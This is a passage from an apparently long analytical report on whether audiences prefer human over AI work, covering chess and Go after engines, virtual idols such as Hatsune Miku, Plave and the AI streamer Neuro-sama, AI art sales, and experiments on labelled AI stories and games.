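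Mittens also owed much of its appeal to people. Will Whalen, a college student, had the idea of pairing a very strong engine with cute eyes. Sean Becker, a Chess.com writer, led the team that gave it a personality, and they made it grind opponents down slowly because they thought that would be funnier than crushing them. Viewers liked the machine as a comic villain, a role that required human opponents. Rozman's video of his struggle against it passed 2.5 million views, and Hikaru Nakamura's video of his 166-move draw passed four million, more than any championship broadcast on Chess.com's list.

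Chess.com still releases themed bots every month, including a set of aliens one June (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*). In 2026 Vinay Bhat, who directs its AI engineering, said he was working on bots that play much more like humans. If they succeed, players will be able to choose between a person and a machine that plays like one, which would be a cleaner test of whether they prefer people than Mittens was.

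### Go

Go players took defeat harder. Lee Sedol had turned professional at 12 and won 18 world titles, and he expected to beat AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind. He lost four games to one in March 2016. In 2019 he resigned from the Korean go association and ended his 25-year career with a match against another program, HanDol, as The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he told the New York Times. He had regarded go as an art that expressed a player's personality, and he said that people had largely lost their awe of creativity and originality since AI arrived.

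Kwon interviewed Jiuheng He, a keen Go player who studies AI at Cornell University, for the 2023 CNN report *How AI turned the ancient sport of Go upside down*. He used to feel that a game was a conversation in which each move revealed the opponent's thoughts, but with an AI he finds "no more dialogue" because he can't follow its logic. Lee had felt something similar during his match against AlphaGo, when a DeepMind engineer sat opposite him and placed the program's stones.

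Players also complain that go has become more uniform. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean world champion, spends more than 70 percent of his training time with the AI program KataGo, and his rivals train in similar ways. If every professional trains with much the same program, their openings are likely to converge, and some players told Kwon that the variety of styles had been the game's charm. These complaints are impressions and are not based on measurements.

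Chess players describe a similar drift. Edmonds reports that players became more cautious about attacking because computers showed how well a bad position can be defended. Many turned to the Berlin Defence, an opening with a reputation for dull draws, and the 2016 championship began with seven draws. But engines have also shown that bold play can work. In a 2017 match, DeepMind's AlphaZero gave up a knight against Stockfish and won the material back about 20 moves later.

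Lee retired because he had stopped enjoying go, and nothing in his account suggests that he had lost his audience. Sam Kahn makes a related complaint about amateur chess in *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, published in Persuasion. After a tournament game, he writes, players and onlookers used to argue for an hour about what should have happened. Now an opponent types the moves into a program, and a hard-fought draw becomes a list of blunders. Kahn no longer finds the game fun. A prediction that audiences will stay can come true even if the performers enjoy their work less.

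The numbers for go are poor. The International Go Federation's *Go Population Survey* (2016) asked national associations about their previous five years, and closed on February 27, 2016, less than two weeks before Lee's match. New membership was rising in 16 countries, steady in 23 and falling in 12, while paying membership was rising in only 5, steady in 25 and falling in 15. Because many associations were already losing paying members before the match, a decline since then would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

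Only scattered figures are available for the years after the match. The Chinese go association claimed 40 million players and 200,000 schools in China, and in 2022 the international Chunlan Cup offered $200,000 in prize money, but there are no earlier figures to compare these with. That year's cup is better known for a scandal. Shin lost his semifinal to Li Xuanhao, a relative newcomer, and one of Li's teammates accused him of using AI. The Chinese association investigated for weeks and found no evidence of cheating. Professional go has survived, with tournaments, stars and sponsors, but it has had nothing like the chess boom.

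### The other games

Critics of the "chess is thriving" argument say its defenders have picked the one game that supports it. Programs reached the top level in backgammon and checkers in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later mastered shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AI systems have also beaten professionals at video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2. None of these games is known for a surge of interest afterwards. If machine superiority were good for a game, the critics argue, more than one game should have benefited.

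Counting players before and after each defeat would settle the matter, but reliable counts are scarce for every game on the list except chess, and go has only a 2016 baseline. Even good data on the video games would be hard to interpret, because commercial games usually lose players as they age. Checkers is complicated for a different reason. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved it, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Chess is far too complex to solve with current technology, so its best players still face positions whose true result nobody knows.

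The critics are right that chess is not evidence that machines make a game more popular. Its boom had other causes, and a forecast based on chess alone would rest on the most favourable case. But the games on their list are not evidence that machines drive people away, since backgammon, checkers, shogi and go all still have tournaments and champions. Reading (c), a paying niche, therefore probably holds for the established board games, while growth looks like an exception.

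The critics' second objection matters more for work outside games. A superhuman chess engine is useless for anything except chess, and nobody saves money by replacing Carlsen with Stockfish. A client who hires a lawyer wants a sound contract, and will be glad to get it from a machine for less. The cinema owner could dismiss his orchestra because people had come for the film, but a chess organiser would have nothing to sell without the players.

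### Coaches, analysts and commentators

Computers have changed the jobs of people who support chess players more than those of the players themselves. Kasparov noted that software gave children a top-level opponent at home, where they had once needed a professional trainer from an early age. Countries with few coaches began to produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15. His record stood until 1991, but by 2010 20 players had earned the title at a younger age than he did. The present record holder, Abhimanyu Mishra, was 12. Some trainers presumably lost pupils to software, although the larger number of serious young players may have brought in new ones.

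Chess analysts no longer study adjourned games overnight. In Fischer's day, officials adjourned a long game after five hours, and each player's assistants, known as seconds, analysed the position before play resumed. Organisers now have players finish in one session, because they could otherwise find the best continuation on any phone as soon as they left the hall. Top players still prepare for months, but they use engines and databases for much of the work that seconds used to do. Fischer had to have his opponent's games tracked down and bound into a book before the 1972 championship.

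Commentators have kept their jobs so far. For the 2026 championship in Geneva, the official broadcast paired the grandmasters Peter Svidler, Peter Leko and Maurice Ashley with an AI tool that predicts moves and another that estimates each player's chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). The software shows who is ahead, and the commentators explain why. Nam Chi-hyung, a South Korean professor who has taught go for more than 20 years, told Kwon that AI can pick the right moves but people need her to interpret them.

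That division of labour depends on machines being bad at explaining, which Chess.com is trying to change. By early 2026 a million people were using its new automated coaches, some modelled on real players. New users in India were soon to get one based on the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. Bhat wants a coach that follows each member around the site, keeps track of their weaknesses and encourages them. For now, people also pay to learn from named humans. Chessable, the company's course business, launched 55 courses in the first quarter of 2026, and its best seller in three years was by the grandmaster Aman Hambleton. Chessable had 630,000 active users, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

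Reading (d) requires a count of people who make a living from chess, and none of this provides one. The world had 1,866 living grandmasters in August 2025, of whom 1,306 were active, but a title does not guarantee an income. Chess.com employed 668 people in early 2026, many of them in jobs such as engineering, customer support and catching cheats that hardly existed in chess before computers.

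## Virtual idols, 1996 to 2026

Pop fans buy songs, a face and a personality, and by the 1990s Japanese talent agencies were already manufacturing much of that for the young singers they called idols. In 1996 HoriPro, one of the largest agencies, launched a virtual idol, a pop performer who exists as a drawn or computer-generated character. Companies and amateurs have since made many more. Most virtual idols have people working behind the character, and what those people do determines whether an idol's success counts against the prediction that audiences will always prefer a human performer.

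| Act | Words and songs | Voice | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoko Date, a computer-animated singer (1996) | Songwriters, and a radio actress for interviews | A hired singer | A hired dancer, as the model for the animation |
| Hatsune Miku, a singing program sold with a cartoon character (2007) | Fans and professional songwriters | Software, using syllables an actress recorded | Animators, in advance |
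| Virtual YouTubers, streamers who appear as animated characters (since 2016) | The hidden performer | The hidden performer | The hidden performer |
| Plave, a Korean boy band (2023) | Five hidden performers | The same five | The same five |
| Neuro-sama, an AI-driven streamer (2022) | A language model | Software | Software |

### Kyoko Date and the forecasts of 1997

HoriPro wanted a star who would not age, cause scandals or throw tantrums, according to Black's *Digital Bodies and Disembodied Voices*. It hired a graphics company, which spent 18 months building the virtual idol Kyoko Date. Her first single, "Love Communication", came out in November 1996, and she hosted a weekly midnight show on a Tokyo radio station. Yoshitaka Hori, the director in charge, boasted in *Virtual idol breaks new ground in cyberspace project* (The Japan Times, 1997) that she had received press coverage no ordinary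 newcomer could get.

Yoshitaka Osawa, billed as the virtual idol Kyoko's manager, thought she could do everything a human idol did. He pointed out that most teenage idols already sang other people's songs in electronically altered voices, so there was "no reason why a computer animation can't do the job" (*Virtual pop idol drives men wild*, The Independent). A columnist in the same newspaper went further, expecting the agency to sack its human talent as soon as Kyoko looked dated, then remake the character.

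Bob Fisher, who ran the British side of the record label R&S, disagreed. *Kyoko* (Forrest, 1997) quoted him that August as saying that if the virtual idol succeeded, "they will have to find a live artist to represent the virtual one".

Kyoko Date's reception did not settle whether audiences will always prefer a human performer. Newspapers called her single a success without giving sales figures, and Forrest described her fans as mainly *otaku*, or obsessive geeks. In 2006 Black judged that images of living women were still more popular than computer-generated ones, and far cheaper to make. Because Kyoko relied on a real singer, dancer and actress, her popularity could only have shown whether fans needed a human face.

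The columnist in The Independent also described Digital Reiko, a rival act that looks more like the acts that later succeeded. Reiko was a 19-year-old Tokyo woman who spent hours online with her fans every day. She lived in an apartment painted blue so that software could drop her image into any background.

### Hatsune Miku

Hatsune Miku, who has no live singer, is a version of Vocaloid, a program that Yamaha developed in 2004. The user enters words and notes, and the program sings them using syllables recorded by an actress, in Miku's case Saki Fujita. Vocaloid at first had modest success with amateur bands that lacked a singer. Crypton Future Media developed the software further and released Miku in August 2007 with a cartoon girl on the box, who was given an age, a height and a taste for dance music. Zaborowski (2018), in *Fans negotiating performer personas*, attributes much of the program's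 breakthrough to the character, though the better software presumably helped too.

Anderson's *Hatsune Miku, Virtual Idols, and Transforming the Popular Music Experience* reports that fans posted their first full-length original songs within a week of the character's release. The early hit "Melt", by the songwriter ryo, has had more than 12 million views on a Japanese video site, and the 2009 album that included it sold over 100,000 copies in a year. Crypton, the company behind Miku, lets fans adapt the character for non-commercial use and release their songs on its record label. Miku has also toured Asia, Europe and the United States, selling out shows with audiences of thousands.

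Miku's concerts have live musicians, but the singer is a hologram performing a pre-programmed routine, so Fisher's forecast was wrong about her. She is much weaker evidence against a general preference for human work, because people wrote her songs. Songwriters who could not sing or find a singer could now reach an audience through her.

Anderson also argues that some songs would be impossible for Miku. Ariana Grande's "thank u, next" depends on her having had the former partners she sings about. Miku has no past and never grows as a performer.

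### What her listeners called real

Zaborowski also could not see how Miku moved anyone, since she never improves and never sings out of tune. In 2012 he studied music audiences in Japan through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and visits to homes, schools and studios. In a Tokyo bar he saw a punk singer move a tough crowd to tears with a clumsily sung ballad about a break-up. A young office worker who had lost himself dancing to three teenage idols told him, "They work so hard", and said their improving singing and dancing gave him strength.

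Two high school boys changed his mind in a karaoke box, where they sang "Melt", a song about a girl in love who dresses up for a boy but can't confess her feelings. In the last lines she asks him to hug her and then adds "...or something". The boys said that Miku had been pretending to be girlish all along, and that those two words revealed her real, cooler personality.

Zaborowski concluded that fans judged Miku's authenticity by emotional realism, a term the media scholar Ien Ang coined in 1985 for fiction that viewers find emotionally, if not literally, true. They did not care that Miku had no body. Fans had built her personality together, and they argued, sometimes nastily, about which traits were really hers.

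This was one afternoon with two enthusiasts, and other people in the same fieldwork cared a great deal about the human involved. The office worker's reason comes close to defining the human premium, since effort can impress him only if somebody is making it. Even some of Miku's listeners credited a person, saying that because her voice is always the same, they could appreciate the quality of the melody and lyrics, which a human wrote.

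### The person inside

Virtual YouTubers, or VTubers, put a live human back behind the character. Software copies the performer's movements onto an animated figure while she talks, sings or plays games for an online audience. Fans call the hidden performer the *nakanohito*, Japanese for "the person inside". Kizuna AI, who started the trend in 2016, had a human voice despite the "AI" in her name, and by 2021 she had more than four million subscribers across three channels. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20,000 VTubers were active worldwide by December 2022.

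Some VTubers earn more than most streamers who show their faces. The Information described the VTuber Ironmouse as the first woman to pass 100,000 paying subscribers on the streaming site Twitch, where only two people had ever had more at the time. Her appeal is her conversation, in which she swears constantly, slips into Spanish and tells viewers when she is not all right.

VTubers usually keep their legal names secret, but many share parts of their personal lives. In November 2026 Koseki Bijou celebrated a million subscribers by bringing her mother on stream, who had never spoken in public and stayed for about an hour, according to The Daily Superchat's *Koseki Bijou Marks 1 Million Subscribers With Her Mother on Stream*.

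Hidden performers can leave, which also brings back the problem HoriPro wanted to escape. GEMS COMPANY, a group of twelve animated idols, had shrunk to nine by 2021 as some of its voice actresses quit. If fans cared only about the characters, the producers could have hired new voice actresses and kept all twelve.

In 2019 Kizuna AI's producers brought in additional people to voice the character, and many fans protested. The following year the company named Nozomi Kasuga as the original voice. The character's looks, name and channel had stayed the same, so the fans were objecting to a change of person. Their protest is some of the best evidence in this field that the human performer mattered, although it does not show how much money or viewing time the character would have lost if Kasuga had been replaced.

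### Plave

The most successful virtual group is Plave, a five-member boy band that Vlast, a Korean technology company, launched in March 2023. Its first release sold 27,000 copies in a week. By February 2025 it was selling 1.03 million, a first for a virtual K-pop act (Pyo 2026, *As virtual idol groups multiply, can any match PLAVE's success?*). Its latest mini album, *Hyperdrive*, sold 1,322,973 copies in the week from October 13 to 19, 2026 (Cha 2026, *PLAVE Achieves Their Highest 1st-Week Sales Yet With "HYPERDRIVE"*). It was the group's fourth release to pass a million in its first week. K-pop fans often buy several copies of an album, so the number of buyers was smaller.

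Plave's *Hyperdrive* entered the Billboard 200, the main American album chart, at number 31. The group's previous best was 145, in May. The Korea Times' *Virtual idol group PLAVE hits No. 31 on Billboard 200* (2026) lists BTS, the most famous Korean group, at 46 that week, though BTS's album was in its 31st week on the chart. Plave sold out two of South Korea's largest indoor venues in 2025. In September 2026 it opened its first world tour with two dates at a stadium in Incheon, according to Edaily's *플레이브, 첫 월드투어 스타디움서 출발… 버추얼돌 새 이정표* (2026).

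People pay for this group without seeing a human face, but humans perform the characters and make the music. Five performers in motion-capture equipment play the members in real time, so they can improvise on stage and chat with fans on live broadcasts. They also produce the songs, write the lyrics and create the choreography. A publicist at a rival label told Pyo that fans had become attached "not only to the characters but also to the personalities behind them".

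Two large companies have done much worse with other kinds of virtual act. In June 2024 HYBE, the company behind BTS, launched SYNDI8, a girl group that drew attention mainly for its voice-synthesis technology and never built much of a following. SM Entertainment's virtual soloist Naevis got a million YouTube views within a week of her debut in September 2024, but she has done little since.

Three acts are too few to show that the live performers made the difference. SYNDI8 also faced a plagiarism controversy, and Plave may have better songs. The Korean critic Kim Hern-sik explains Plave's popularity without crediting the performers, arguing that young fans care about characters and not about whether something is real or fake. Several new five-member virtual groups debuted in 2026. One of them, OWIS, reportedly includes former members of established girl groups. The new groups' sales should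 show whether hidden human performers are enough for a virtual group to succeed.

Plave's producers are not saving money on performers, either. They still have five, and they also pay for motion-capture technology that took years to develop. Cinema owners in 1929 replaced orchestras to cut costs, but a virtual idol with a hidden performer gives the supplier no obvious cost advantage, the *C* in the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*.

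### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is the best-known case with no hidden performer. A British programmer who goes by Vedal built her as a bot that played a rhythm game, then relaunched her as a VTuber in December 2022. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generates what she says. Viewers know this, so deception can't explain her following.

Her biggest success came on January 5, 2026, when Vedal's channel passed 160,000 active subscriptions and became the most subscribed on Twitch. The leading human streamer, Jynxzi, had about 74,000, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026).

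Neuro-sama's subscription record overstates her regular support. Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform's most-subscribed channel* estimates that about 158,000 of the subscriptions were gifts, which fans buy for other viewers and which expire unless someone renews them. Before the surge, the channel had about 7,500 subscriptions. Horetski's (2026) *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987's AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* reports that Jynxzi was back in first place by January 26, with 81,676. Not all the money in these events comes from fans. During an earlier record-setting event, the official account of the video game Valorant added more than 18,000 subscriptions, according to PCGamesN.

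Somebody still has to pay for gift subscriptions. At $4.99 a month, the price Ye and colleagues give, 158,000 subscriptions come to about $790,000 before any discounts. That spending reveals a preference, though it may come from a fairly small number of generous fans.

Ye and colleagues also compared ordinary streams, leaving out special events, which makes for a fairer comparison. They collected about 20 hours of broadcasts by Neuro-sama and 23 hours each by Filian and Camila, two human VTubers with similar styles and audiences. Of the people who typed in Neuro-sama's chat, 1.59 percent also bought a paid message, compared with 1.18 and 0.83 percent for the two humans. Neuro-sama received about 41 paid messages an hour, and each of the humans received about 12.

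Viewers were partly paying for different things. About 85 percent of Neuro-sama's paid messages tried to steer the show, for example by asking her a question, while more than half of those sent to the human VTubers reacted to something the performer had already said or done. Because making an AI say something unexpected is a game in itself, the higher rate doesn't show that viewers value an AI more than a human who offers the same thing. It does count against the idea that people won't pay once they know the performer isn't human.

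### What Neuro-sama's fans say

The same researchers surveyed 334 fans, recruited mostly through fan groups, and interviewed 12. More than half watched almost every day, so the answers come from devoted fans. Nearly all said Neuro-sama's streams comforted them. Fans often said she was more authentic than a human VTuber because she has no *nakanohito*, the human performer who can slip out of character. One described her as "a complete role-play that never breaks character". Zaborowski's karaoke singers considered a character authentic if her feelings rang true, whereas consistency mattered most to these fans.

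Most of the fans surveyed still saw Neuro-sama as something people had made. Asked how they saw her, 72 percent chose a technical project by excellent developers, 70 percent a virtual friend and 69 percent an "electronic daughter", and they could pick more than one. Among those who had paid, 81 percent said they wanted to express affection for her and 77 percent wanted to support Vedal and his work. Vedal is also part of the show, and a fan quoted by Tubefilter describes Vedal's job as making her better at trolling him. In November 2026 she played the card game Uno on stream with three guests and traded insults with them, according to The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan*. Like the chess bot Mittens, she appeals to audiences partly because she teases humans.

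Fans have also protested on behalf of an AI character. When Vedal's second character, Evil Neuro, had a birthday stream, many viewers thought he had spent less on it than on the one for her sister, Neuro-sama. Some became committed fans out of anger, and one told the researchers that the controversy had made them a firm member of the "swarm", as the fans call themselves. Kizuna AI's fans also sided with her against her producers, and this kind of loyalty does not seem to require a human performer.

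Audiences reacted differently when a human streamer offered an AI version of himself. On September 7, 2026, the 22-year-old streamer N3on announced his "last stream as a human being" and launched a round-the-clock AI stream on the site Kick. Viewers called him a sellout. He then claimed that the stream was not AI and promised that he would still stream every day himself (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*). N3on's viewers had come to watch him, whereas Neuro-sama had never replaced anyone her fans already loved. The backlash was only a few days old and does not show how many people kept watching.

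### How the forecasts fared

Miku and Plave have filled large venues without a live artist to represent them in public, contrary to Fisher's prediction that a successful virtual star would need one. A more accurate prediction would have been that a virtual star needs a live person performing the character off screen, which is true of Plave and nearly all VTubers.

Osawa was right that an animation could do the visible part of an idol's job, though it took about a decade and a different kind of character. The columnist predicted that agencies would discard the human talent, but this mostly hasn't happened. Virtual idols have given thousands of performers a new way to work, and fans objected when Kizuna AI's producers treated her voice as interchangeable. On reading (d), employment, the evidence points to growth so far, but it is incomplete because no count exists of how many VTubers earn a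 living. On reading (a), most of the audience has stayed with human performers, especially if those hidden behind avatars count as human.

Many people therefore pay to watch performers with no visible human body. It is much less certain that they will pay for performers with no human mind, because only the AI-driven acts test this. Neuro-sama is the strongest evidence that they will, since a model generates her words and thousands of people pay to hear them. But she is only one act, and most of her paying fans say they want to support her human developer. A better test would be whether an AI streamer kept its subscribers for years after its creator had sold it to a company and left the show.

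## Pictures, stories and computer games made by AI, 2018 to 2026

Neuro-sama's fans know who built her, but researchers can easily hide or change the name on a picture or a story. Visual art and fiction have therefore produced the most direct tests of whether people value work because a human made it.

Forecasts multiplied after image generators became widely available in 2022. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues wrote that AI might soon replace products of human creativity, though sceptics thought this unlikely. Sheena Iyengar of Columbia Business School was sceptical. After finding that people rated art lower when they thought AI had made it, she said the bias reaffirmed "the special resonance of human creativity", and the school told artists that they "shouldn't live in fear". In 2024 *The New Yorker* published Ted Chiang's essay "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make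 Art". Conlon and Schwardmann cite it for the view that humans have better taste, whereas Iyengar's claim is about the extra value people place on work they believe a human made.

### What collectors paid

In October 2018, Christie's in New York sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, far above its top estimate of $10,000. The Paris collective Obvious had made the blurred portrait with an algorithm trained on old paintings. Dazed cited a 2017 study in which people compared AI artworks with pieces from Art Basel, a contemporary art fair, and mostly preferred the AI works.

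In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. When people learned how he had made it, Twitter "exploded in outrage", according to Nautilus. The judges said they had not known that Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway. Neither the critics nor the judges had much to lose by reacting as they did, so the episode is weak evidence of what people would buy.

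In November 2024 a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot, drew 27 bids at Sotheby's and sold for over $1 million, against an estimate of $120,000 to $180,000 (Fortune, 2024). In early 2025 Christie's held an auction of AI art called *Augmented Intelligence*, and about 6,500 people signed a protest against it. The auction raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). The top lot, by Refik Anadol, sold for $277,200.

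Scientific American noted that the Christie's sale had beaten its estimates, but some of that margin came from fees. Christie's prices include a 26 percent buyer's fee, while its estimates leave it out. Without the fee, the bids totaled $578,400. Claire Silver's *daughter* was listed at $44,100, within its estimate of $40,000 to $60,000, but its winning bid was $35,000.

These sales disprove the claim that nobody would pay for machine-made art, but they show little else. An auction needs only two keen bidders, and the whole Christie's sale came to about one dollar in every 89,000 of an art market conservatively estimated at $65 billion. Buyers were also paying for more than a machine's output. Anadol is a well-known artist, and the robot's picture was the first by a humanoid robot to be sold at a major auction house, which no later picture can be.

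Botto, an image-generating system that the artist Mario Klingemann conceived in 2021, is the closest thing to an artist without a human. About 5,000 people still steer it with their feedback, and some of them have had a financial interest in its success. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that Botto supports itself and this network financially, and gave a figure of $6 million.

### Commercial pictures and artists' incomes

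Most working illustrators and photographers sell to customers who need a picture to use in something else. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a marketplace for such images with 62,000 producers and more than 3.2 million pictures. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2025 that the buyers might be writers who want an image for a blog post or a business that needs one for a pamphlet.

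After the marketplace admitted labelled AI images, total sales rose and human creators were crowded out. Goldberg called the possibility that AI could dominate such markets completely "a real policy concern". The buyers spent their own money and could tell which images came from AI, so this is strong evidence against reading (a), that most of the audience stays with human work, for pictures that serve a practical purpose. The AI images may also have been cheaper or closer to what buyers wanted, so buyers may still have placed some premium on human work, but it was often too small to change what they bought.

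Evidence on artists' incomes is thinner. In a 2026 article on artists' work, the economist Makridis finds that the early effects of generative AI appear in employment and contracting, and that wages did not immediately fall. But average wages can hold steady even when artists as a group earn less. Suppose five illustrators earn $20 an hour and five earn $40, and three of the cheaper ones lose all their work. The average wage of those still working rises from $30 to about $34, while the group's total income falls by a fifth.

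Some artists have also chosen to withhold work. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work. In November 2022 the site introduced an image generator and by default allowed artists' work to be used for training AI. Digital artists who did not use AI then published 21 percent fewer works relative to makers of physical crafts, whom the generator threatened less. Lin attributes this to artists keeping their work out of the training data, so the drop does not show that demand for their work fell.

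By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), AI-made products had flooded online marketplaces, but shoppers favoured human-made ones. An analyst named Zhang suggested that demand for AI-made apps was weak either because inexperienced people were using AI to build apps that weren't very good, or because shoppers wanted something scarce with human value added. Better AI would fix the first problem but not the second, because only the second involves a premium on human work. Zhang expects people to grow fonder of whatever parts of a product AI is less likely to have made.

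### What people say, and how they rate identical work

Surveys, in which people don't have to spend any money, favour human work most clearly. In the survey by Sultana and colleagues, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, and 64.3 percent agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth or a personal touch. Respondents rated their preference between human and AI work at 1.73 on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI". On that scale this is a strong preference for human work, although the researchers call it weak. The question compared human work with visible effort to AI work with no visible process, so it did not separate a preference for human work from a preference for visible effort. The signs of effort that respondents noticed most were videos of the process and records of the time spent, and such signs also improved their opinion of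 AI work.

East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a similar preference. It also includes a dissent from someone named Drake, who thinks art's worth lies "in the message, not the effort" and expects AI tools to bring an explosion of high-quality art.

Label experiments show that at least part of this preference depends on who people think made the work. Bellaiche and colleagues found that people liked the same paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, profundity and worth, when told that AI rather than a human had made them. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found a similar, persistent bias against creative work disclosed as AI-made. Other studies found that AI labels reduce awe and, in turn, empathy (Columbia Business School summarises five of them). AI labels also make music less appealing.

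Horton, White and Iyengar tested how labels affect people's views of art in six experiments with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023, reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* In one exercise, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labelled as human-made. Work labelled as a collaboration between humans and AI fell in between.

One of their findings bears on whether human artists can charge more. People valued a human-made picture more highly when they saw it next to AI art, but according to Columbia Business School, the same picture got no such boost when nobody mentioned AI. Horton advises artists to remind buyers that much of the art on the shopping site Etsy comes from algorithms. If the effect depends on comparison, it might grow as AI art spreads, which would support Puntoni and Altman's expectation. It might also fade once AI art is so common that buyers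 stop noticing it, and experiments that last a few minutes can't show which will happen.

Some of the dislike of AI art is moral. In a series of experiments described in Scientific American, people who learned how AI art is created found it less morally acceptable but just as attractive. Telling them that a work had been successful did not make it more morally acceptable.

### When there is no label

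When pictures are unlabelled, people tend to think the ones they like best were made by humans. Chen and colleagues found this in an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten posted in late 2024, with 24 pictures by humans and 26 by AI. The link between liking a picture and thinking it human-made appeared for all 50 pictures, and was about as strong for the AI-made ones as for the human-made ones. The median participant identified 60 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50.

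Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite, only slightly below the 52 percent expected from choosing at random. Among those with the most positive opinion, 60 percent did. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people picked an AI favourite and believed a human had made it.

The picture test asked people to name their favourite after judging who made each picture, so they may have chosen from among those they had already called human. To check this, Chen and colleagues used an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and judged who wrote each one only afterwards. Readers were still 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human with each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, although the AI poems had higher ratings overall. The gap in ratings between poems that readers believed were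 human and those they believed were AI was about as large as the effect of telling them the author.

Any preference audiences have for human work protects artists less when nobody can check who made a picture, because it then benefits whatever people believe is human-made, including a great deal of AI work. Makridis argues that if audiences do value human-made work, credible proof of who made it becomes economically important.

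### A short story, for money and time

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether the label effect survives when readers have something to lose. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, roughly representative in age, race and gender. All read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and then the opening of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. The researchers told half the participants this and left the other half to assume that Brown was the author.

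The experimenters stopped the story just as the professor began a reply to a student. To read the rest, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or do up to six minutes of dull typing. They stated the most money they would pay and the longest they would type, and a random draw then set the amount required. Anyone whose maximum was at least that high paid or typed that amount and read on. Naming a false maximum could only hurt a participant. For example, someone willing to pay 20 cents who said 10 would miss the ending if the price fell in between.

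The familiar label effect appeared in the ratings, where the AI-labelled story scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of qualities such as authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and 0.28 is usually considered a small to moderate difference. But average offers of money were about 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, and average offers of work differed by 0.04 minutes. People also spent about 2 percent less time reading the AI-labelled version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

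Abel and Johnson then asked whether participants would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. Of all participants, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5 percent said they would pay more for AI writing. Those who would pay more for human writing most often said that it is more meaningful, and almost two thirds of them mentioned writers' livelihoods. Compared with similar people who thought Brown was the author, this group rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower and read it slightly faster, but offered almost the same money and time for the rest of it.

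The finding of no difference is less conclusive than it sounds. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a loss of about 1.3 cents. The reported figures imply a margin of error of a little over 2 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. It does rule out a premium for human work of more than about 13 percent of the average offer, far less than the premium many people say they would pay.

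Readers were also halfway through the story when they made an offer, and probably wanted to know how it ended. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading something with an AI label, which is the decision that matters in a shop.

### Computer games by people and by AI

Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, run between July and September 2026, goes further because buyers chose between different products as well as different labels. Its three studies involved 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 games.

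In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it, trying the new version each time. For the AI's games, a language model received one standard prompt asking it to make the basic game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play", then wrote a single message to the same coding agent. The model could not test the result or ask for changes, so the rules favoured the humans.

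The participants then became customers and offered up to $1 from their bonuses for each other's games and the AI's. Human designers received whatever the customer offered. On average, customers offered $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones.

Professionals did somewhat better than amateurs but still lost to AI. In Study 2, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators made games under the same rules, and in Study 3, 549 new customers judged them alongside amateur and AI games. The professionals' games scored 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's, about half the gap in Study 1. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, polished and creative. Humans did not stand out among the best games either, although hundreds of different designers might have been expected to beat one model answering the same prompt repeatedly.

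The length of the instructions may explain part of the gap. Amateurs wrote about 60 words per game in total, professionals 89 and the AI 235. Coming up with ideas is tiring for people, and the AI may have won by including more of them.

Before seeing what the AI could do, amateur designers predicted that its games would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professional designers predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game.

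Both amateurs and professionals seem to have erred mostly by overestimating what their own games would fetch. Amateurs expected $0.52 for a game and got $0.37, while professionals expected $0.55 and got $0.35. The gap that amateurs predicted between their own games and AI games implies that they expected roughly $0.43 for an AI game, not far below the $0.47 that customers offered in Study 1. People who judge AI work accurately may therefore still make wrong predictions if they overrate their own work.

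### What the games experiment shows about the premium

In Study 1 the AI's lead was 11.8 cents among customers who did not know who had designed each game and 7.5 cents among those who did. That 4.3-cent difference could be a human premium, but it could easily be chance. If knowing the designer had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up about a third of the time (*p* = 0.33). Pooling the studies shrank the difference to the 0.8 cents reported earlier.

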